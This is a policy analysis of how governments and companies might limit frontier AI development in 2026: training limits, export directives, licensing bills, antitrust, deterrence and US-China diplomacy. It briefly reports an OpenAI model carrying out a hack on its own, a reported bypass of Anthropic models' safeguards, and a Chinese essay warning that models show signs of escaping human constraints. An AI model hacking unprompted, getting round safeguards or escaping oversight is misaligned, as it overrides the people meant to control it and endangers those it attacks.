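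In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for the evaluation group METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in nine months as it previously did in about five years. The acceleration is surprising because each further reduction normally takes more compute than the last.

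The change may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the steep fall is a one-time catch-up by one company. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, fixed the problem in March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once, using computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. A few more models would help to settle the question, since a catch-up should end soon.

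Even if the acceleration continues, it doesn't show that newcomers can now build the same models more cheaply, because METR plotted loss against each model's release date, not against the compute used to train it. If OpenAI improved its models by spending more, newcomers would have to spend more to match them. If it found better algorithms, newcomers would save money only after they learned the methods through publications, former employees or theft.

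Open-weight models stayed roughly three to four months behind the leading models between October 2025 and December 2026. If the leaders have sped up, this steady lag means that the followers have too. The gap in ability would still have grown, because three months of faster progress adds more ability. This is only rough evidence, because the lags come from test scores, which also reflect reinforcement learning.

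Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not go past each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Because loss measures how well a model predicts text, regulators wouldn't have to lower such a limit each time training became more efficient, as they would with a compute threshold.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A word with a total log-perplexity of 1.4 averages 0.7 per token when split into two tokens, but 0.47 when split into three. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem.

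Two other problems are harder to fix. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also look for better training methods while the limit held. Any they found would let them advance quickly once the limit rose, and would make training cheaper for newcomers who learned of them.

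## What legal powers exist, and what new law would be needed?

Someone must have the legal power to enforce a common limit on training. As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to get permission before training a model. The government has more power over finished models, and in the summer of 2026 it influenced when two companies could offer their best ones to the public.

A law can restrict who develops a model, who releases it or who has access to it. Only restrictions on development directly limit the number of developers. A company that can't release its new model can still use it for research and start training the next one. Restrictions on release and access could eventually drive some developers out by reducing the revenue that pays for training, but they would have to last much longer than those of 2026.

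American law controls who may develop or hold some other dangerous technologies and materials, but it has no equivalent for AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs a licence to operate a nuclear reactor, whether or not it sells the electricity. Laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain deadly pathogens.

### Two interrupted releases

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding, with the help of classified tests, which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the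 government would help choose. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers who took part would still decide when to launch a model.

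Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and common to other models. It had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

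On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June it withdrew the whole directive (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

OpenAI had intended to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

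Neither episode stopped anyone from training models, and both companies released stronger ones in the autumn. The rule on foreign employees came closest to limiting development, because researchers who can't use their company's best model will probably work more slowly. The rule lasted two weeks for Mythos 5. If Commerce had kept it for a year, it might have weakened Anthropic as a developer.

### Whether export law reaches this far

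Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is poorly suited to a worldwide rule, because it would be hard to argue that every foreign Claude user might be working for one of those services.

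It is also doubtful that using a model through the internet counts as exporting it, because the weights never leave the company's computers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce lacks that power now.

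An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises another possible defence, an exception in the export rules for widely distributed software. The exception might apply even though Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights. If Commerce argues that letting a foreigner use the model amounts to exporting it, it would have difficulty denying that letting the whole public use it is much like publishing it.

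An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike the directive down. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies. The withdrawal also ended the immediate dispute and probably left the main questions unsettled. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's legal authority was plausible. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint was that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may use this power or what standard it must apply.

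### Licensing in all but name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now licenses frontier models without a law authorizing it. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies equally.

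The think tank overstates the legal conflict when it calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the clause against mandatory licensing. The clause limits only what one section of the order authorises, and a later section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. The think tank's claim is stronger as a description of practice, since OpenAI delayed a planned launch and waited for approval. Still, this evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay without any threat.

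Unwritten licensing is also easy to abuse. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because the company had been in conflict with the Department of War since February. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to the same selective treatment. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

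Since then, the administration has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September it issued a second executive order, on "super intelligence", and announced the accord with six companies. The vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each should have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board-level review. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The commitments are still voluntary and apply only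 to existing developers, so a new company could enter the field without making any.

California, New York and Illinois have binding laws that require frontier developers to be open about their models, write safety plans and report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those that became law mostly matched what companies already did. One of the failed bills, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to have a safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down.

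### What a licence to develop would contain

Requiring a development licence would make it illegal to start a large training run without permission. Legislators would have to decide which runs the requirement covers, what conditions a developer must meet, how inspectors would check compliance, and what happens to a developer who breaks the rules.

The simplest threshold is the compute used in one run, but a developer could avoid it by splitting the work into smaller runs. A company that did ten runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP each time, although its total would nearly equal the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A licence could therefore apply to a company's total compute over a year and, like MIRI's draft treaty, also cover further training of existing models.

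Licence conditions could include security against theft by states, tests at set points during training and a ban on publishing the model's weights without separate approval. They could also limit how much of its research a company hands over to AI systems. Inspectors would need the right to enter data centres, examine training records and interview staff in private. The law could also require chip sellers and cloud companies to check that large customers have a licence. A small number of suppliers would then do much of the enforcement, as pharmacists do when they check prescriptions.

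Penalties have to be large compared with what cheating could earn. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.1 per cent of the roughly $1 billion cost of the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If an illegal model were worth $5 billion to its developer even after discovery, and inspectors caught half of all cheats, only a fine above $10 billion would make cheating unprofitable. A regulator could instead take away the company's licence or its chips, and prosecutors could charge the executives responsible.

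A licensing requirement doesn't necessarily limit the number of AI developers. If anyone who met the standard could get a licence, as with driving, the requirement would reduce the number only by making development harder or more expensive. Issuing a fixed number of licences, as many cities have done for taxis, would limit the number directly, but officials would then have to choose which developers get one.

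### Is licensing enforceable, and whom would it favour?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that malicious developers would ignore the rules, so governments would have to watch data centres ever more closely as training became cheaper, and would gain a few years at most. Their evidence was that training an image-recognition system of fixed quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and that Falcon, then a leading open model, needed fewer than 400 chips.

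Later developments support them on licences tied to fixed abilities. A 44-fold fall in the compute needed over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than even the lowest estimate Barnett cites. But a licence limited to the largest training runs is easier to enforce than it was in 2023, because a company that needs 300,000 chips is much easier to find than one that needs 400. Neither kind of licence would bind developers in other countries unless their governments adopted it.

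They also argue that licensing would entrench the leading companies, which could then shape the rules and dismiss critics as uninformed. If most businesses had to choose among a few models, the same mistakes would also recur across businesses. A job applicant whom one model wrongly rejected might be turned down by every employer that used it.

The licensing threshold partly determines how much licensing would entrench the leaders. If meeting the conditions cost $20 million, that would add 2 per cent to the chip costs of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which few newcomers could afford anyway. It would triple the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, for which the chips cost about $10 million, and could shut out universities and start-ups. A high threshold would protect newcomers better but would not cover efficient models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

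A fixed number of licences would create a stronger barrier, since even a careful and well-funded newcomer would have to wait for one to become available. Legislators could reopen licences to competition every few years, but a developer that had spent billions on data centres would have a strong reason to lobby for renewal.

Some opponents of licensing would regulate uses of AI instead, so that developers stay free to experiment. Supporters of rules on models reply that such rules put the burden on developers and leave everyone else freer to use the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that both approaches face serious objections, and that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models. More basically, rules on uses are a weak way to limit who can build dangerous systems, because someone planning an attack can ignore them.

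### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A September Senate draft would have overridden such laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

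The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It began as part of a 269-page draft, and Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it as a separate bill in July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting substantial later modifications. It covered a company as soon as the company started training such a model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

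King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the bill licenses the independent organisations that judge whether a developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. The developer would not need a licence to train a model. Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a true licensing system, in which developers would need approval to release an advanced model but not to train one. This would put the summer's informal arrangement into law, which might make it fairer but would leave the number of developers much the same.

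The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, would intervene earliest. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. This would close a large gap in the MONITOR Act, which would let a company use an unreleased model to build a more dangerous one.

The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used in development. These include compute, so CAISI could in effect forbid training runs above a certain size. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

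| Proposal | What a developer needs before release | Could it stop a developer from training? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | An adequate safety plan, judged by licensed verifiers | Not through a licence, though the regulator could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR | Government approval | Not through its licence, which applies to release |
| SAFE AI | Government tests, including before internal use | Yes, by limiting compute or the pace of progress |

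Even the SAFE AI Act would slow current AI developers rather than determine who may develop AI. If Gan's model of the race is right, slowing them may matter more than how many there are.

Most of the proposed law's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Over those 18 months, a training run that now needs 32,000 chips could shrink to about 6,200 if training became three times as efficient each year, or to about 1,000 if it became ten times as efficient each year. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described this as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger.

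None of the three is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

A fourth proposal would go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The ban would apply to development, but officials would have to decide before training whether a planned model would be superintelligent.

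### European and Chinese law

The European Union's AI Act goes further than American federal law, but it too mainly regulates the market. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

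The Commission can also have a company restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it does not require a licence for training. An American company that objected to the rules could stop selling the model in Europe and keep training. Losing European customers would be expensive, so the Commission has some influence over how companies train models, but it cannot directly veto training.

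China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. They don't apply to a developer that offers no such service to people in mainland China. Officials therefore tightly control which chatbots the public can use, largely to restrict what those chatbots produce, but the rules don't require a company such as Moonshot to get a licence before training a model. The government can also put pressure on companies in other ways, so it probably has more power than the written rules suggest.

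### Free speech and the encryption disputes

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a military item, and anyone who wanted to publish it online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it.

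In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the rules requiring a licence to export encryption software. It found that his source code, the version of the program that people can read, was speech because cryptographers use such code to exchange ideas. It held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a decision. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

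These cases give developers an argument against requiring a licence to publish weights, but they could still lose. Nobody can learn an idea by reading several trillion numbers, and the 1999 panel was careful not to extend its ruling to all software. A court might also accept a stricter rule if the danger were great enough. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

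A release licence would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it had published standards, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. The August 2026 framework is unpublished, so it isn't clear whether it has any of these. Without them, officials could also make approval depend on the political content of a model's output, as the Center for American Progress fears.

A limit on training is easier to defend against a free speech challenge. It could apply to every large training run regardless of the model's output, and it would restrict the use of machines before anyone had used the model to write or publish anything. Developers could reply that the Supreme Court has treated creating information as speech, most clearly in a 2011 case on the sale of pharmacy records. No court has settled how that principle applies to training. A compute threshold would probably have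 a better chance in court than a decision about each model, because it gives officials less room to favour particular opinions.

### Antitrust law

Companies could reduce their own number by merging, or agree among themselves to stop training above a certain level. Antitrust law limits both.

The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Under the government's 2023 merger guidelines, regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If the four substantive closed providers had equal shares, the total would be 2,500, and a merger of two of them would raise it to 3,750. Regulators presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800, so this merger would far exceed both thresholds. Even a president who supported the merger couldn't guarantee it, because states and private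 parties can also sue to block it.

An agreement between companies to pause training would come under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Supreme Court has limited the use of safety as a defence. In 1978 it considered an engineers' association's rule against members competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that companies can't defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unsafe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

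AI companies have more freedom to exchange safety research, follow common standards or lobby together for a legal limit. In July, Senator Adam Schiff and his Republican colleague Jim Banks introduced a bill that would make it easier for companies to share warnings about threats such as distillation, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill is much narrower than one that would let companies agree on how much to train.

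The government may already be able to protect a broader agreement under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may threaten national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A joint pause would be an unusual use, because the act exists mainly to increase production. A clearer solution would be a new law that exempts safety agreements from antitrust law if a public authority approves them, and requires that authority to reject terms that merely keep newcomers out.

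### Emergency powers

A president who believed a training run was about to produce something catastrophic would have few clear powers to stop it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the property involved must have some foreign connection. The act is a poor fit for an American company training a model in Texas, though a president might point to the company's foreign investors. It also exempts informational materials, and developers could invoke that exemption if the government tried to stop them from publishing.

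Acting without any law would be riskier still. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who sent officials into a data centre might interrupt a training run for a few days before a court intervened, but the company could then resume it.

A bill in the House would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. Its sponsors presented it in July after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's halting orders have a similar purpose. An order to the developer would not affect a copy that someone had already stolen or published.

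Officials would also have to know about a dangerous training run in time to act. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The review he introduced in 2026 is voluntary, so an emergency law would need to require developers to report large runs before they begin.

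## Would governments, companies and the public accept a limit?

A lasting limit would need support from rival governments that could each gain by ignoring it, and from companies and voters who would bear some of the burden. Congress may never pass a law requiring developers to report large training runs, and even if it did, American officials would learn nothing from it about runs in China.

### Threatening sabotage

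*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan for states that don't trust one another. The plan combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Deterrence is meant to restrain the great powers. A government that saw a rival rushing to build superintelligence would fear that the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. To prevent either outcome, the government could hack the rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Each power would know that the others could do this, so none would dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of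 the AI superpowers.

Nonproliferation targets terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights, and AI companies would block malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness means making more chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan, adopting AI in the armed forces, and preparing for the disruption that automation may cause.

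Of the three, only nonproliferation directly limits who can build dangerous AI. Deterrence leaves the great powers able to build it but gives them a reason not to. Deterrence would still work better with few such powers, because each has to watch all the others. Five powers would have to make 20 separate judgements about whether a rival is getting too close to building it, compared with two judgements for two powers.

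The main weakness of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that a government must judge when to act against a rival's project before it succeeds, when the evidence may be unclear. Mutual assured destruction, by contrast, threatens a response to a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a project becomes a bid for domination. A rival could also make large gains through better algorithms without building anything visible to satellites.

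An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could also start a war. Suppose a rival's success would do a government 100 units of harm and a war would do 1,000, and that sabotage always works but has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. Sabotage then does 50 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. By the time a government is that confident, the rival may have nearly finished. If the government thinks domination would be as bad as war, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and the government has reason to attack projects that would probably have failed anyway.

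Sabotage may also cause only a delay. A developer with copies of its weights and code can resume work elsewhere and will probably hide the next project better. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These steps would make a mistaken attack less likely or less deadly. But letting rivals look inside requires some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace, and it conflicts with the secrecy needed to protect model weights from theft.

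### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. In an article for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who helps lead work on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, examines why so few states have them and draws lessons for AI.

President Kennedy relied on a secret study that named eight countries likely to get nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not, although they had the industry and the scientists. The forecasters had assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. Robichaud concludes that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks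 and decided against building one. About two dozen still keep some of the ability to do so as a precaution.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it. In return, they received help with civilian nuclear technology, and the countries that had tested a bomb promised not to share it and to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty was weak at first because France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes.

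Governments strengthened the nuclear non-proliferation system after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries agreed to sell certain equipment only under international inspection. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. After 1974 only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built the bomb, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

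It is hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that didn't want them gave up little by signing, so the treaty's near-universal membership doesn't prove that it restrained anyone. It probably mattered most to undecided countries, because it gave them some assurance that their neighbours weren't building a bomb either. Security guarantees may have done more to dissuade countries such as Germany and Japan, which had powerful enemies nearby.

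The offer of civilian nuclear technology gave countries a reason to join the treaty, but American exports of civilian nuclear facilities had also helped spread the means of making bomb fuel. A country can still come very close to a weapon while complying with the treaty. The same bargain would be harder to design for AI. Unlike a power reactor, which can't explode like a bomb, an AI model may be both the civilian product and the dangerous one. For example, a model that repairs a bank's software can also find ways to break into it.

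Giving up advanced AI would also cost a country more than giving up nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon earns no money, so a government that feels safe without one saves a great deal by not building it. An advanced AI system can earn revenue and make other industries more productive. Choosing not to build, which kept the number of nuclear states low, would therefore be less attractive for AI, unless countries that gave up frontier training could rely on someone else's systems.

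Hiroshima had shown leaders what nuclear controls were meant to prevent, and inspectors know which activities can lead to a weapon. Asterisk notes that there is no such consensus on which AI activities are unsafe. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Michael O'Hanlon writes that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier. That is true of a few dozen chips in an office, but much less true of the 32,000 needed for a large training run.

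The nuclear record also gives supporters of a limit two reasons to worry. The nonproliferation system took about three decades to become strong, but a new AI ability may spread within months. Limiting the number of nuclear states did not stop an arms race between the existing ones. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

### What the United States and China might agree on

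The most obvious interest the United States and China share is keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. The Brookings collection is written by participants in unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. In it, Kyle Chan proposes that both countries adopt common safeguards against the use of AI for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, so that a criminal refused by an American model couldn't simply switch to a Chinese one. The two countries could also share information about people who had tried to misuse AI. An emergency hotline would help if, for example, a terrorist group attacked one country's power grid and made the attack appear to come from the other.

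The Chinese contributors support this, with conditions. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to start with small, specific projects and to leave room for economic development. He opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. Zheng Lefeng writes that cooperation should restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous abilities without constraining either country's AI development. Zheng also doubts that cooperation between two countries would be enough, since a criminal could go to whichever third country had the weakest rules.

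Common safeguards would do little about open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. To keep such models from terrorists, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on which ones developers may publish. China would lose more than the United States, because its companies make most of the best open-weight models.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that humans didn't intend and threaten human survival. The China researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on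 superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers treat the essay as the journal's own view, not as a change in policy.

The essay doesn't call for slower development. It accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, of splitting the AI supply chain with one-sided export controls and of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It also cites World Bank figures that show a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture funding for AI. A treaty that kept the number of developers small would make that imbalance permanent, so China would find it hard to support one while presenting itself as a champion of developing countries. 青原 recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust, but it wouldn't restrict any dangerous system.

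Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump said he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent, the treasury secretary, said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

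Trump could accept a deal with China and still reject global rules, so his two statements are compatible. But jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's own brief record. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which falls well short of a limit on training.

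Earlier talks between the United States and China had equally modest results. Official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 produced nothing substantive. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment Zheng describes as largely symbolic. A limit on training would be harder to agree on because both countries would have to give up something they value, whereas neither wants to hand nuclear decisions to AI.

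Export controls on chips are a particular obstacle. The American rule on renting overseas chips to Chinese companies took effect on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) expected the new restrictions to strain relations. China would probably want the controls relaxed in return for accepting inspections. American officials would then have to give up their best means of slowing China before knowing whether it would keep its promises.

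A limit would also affect the United States and China differently. Stopping training at present levels would preserve the US lead, while letting China catch up first would remove the lead that makes some officials feel safe enough to negotiate. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run, which would leave politics as the main obstacle. The argument is fairly convincing for large data centres, but checks for small hidden clusters are still weak, so a cautious government could also have technical reasons to refuse.

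Sharing methods for testing AI and making it safe would be an easier first step for the United States and China than a joint limit. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both countries would benefit. The United States may lead in developing tests, while China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. Sharing tests wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but it could help the two governments develop a common measure of danger, which they would need before they could agree on a limit.

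### How cutting countries off can create new developers

A country that can buy good AI from a reliable supplier has less reason to build its own. The American order that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 made American suppliers look less reliable. According to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government released its Alibaba-based model two days later, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

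Lawfare describes these announcements as deliberate responses to American policy. The timing of the advertising supports this, but Rio's project, like Z.ai's release that week, almost certainly began before the restriction. The project made the city less dependent on American companies but did not make it a frontier developer.

Suppose that 30 countries could afford to train an advanced model, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of starting a national project if it can rely on buying access to one. On average, one or two would start. If losing access raised the chance to 20 per cent, the average would rise to six. The real numbers are unknown, but even a small effect on each country could outweigh the benefit of excluding one or two dangerous customers.

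Few of these projects would reach the frontier soon, because most of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States and China. But many governments could afford the roughly $100 million of chips needed for a three-month training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. National projects are therefore a bigger problem for a limit on a fixed level of ability than for a limit on the most advanced systems.

Badly designed controls can also encourage countries to publish the weights of the models they build. The short-lived American rule of January 2025 put many countries in a middle tier with restricted access to chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule exempted published weights, so a country that trained a model on American-controlled hardware could escape the controls by publishing the model's weights. CSIS expected such countries to gradually move away from American influence and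 develop their own, less advanced technologies.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese companies win foreign markets. In July Xi offered to help other countries develop AI and promised to train thousands of people in developing countries. But Beijing was tightening control over its most advanced technology at the same time, according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026).

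Chinese officials had already discussed limiting exports of their country's AI models. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release (CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026)). In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging three-level system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

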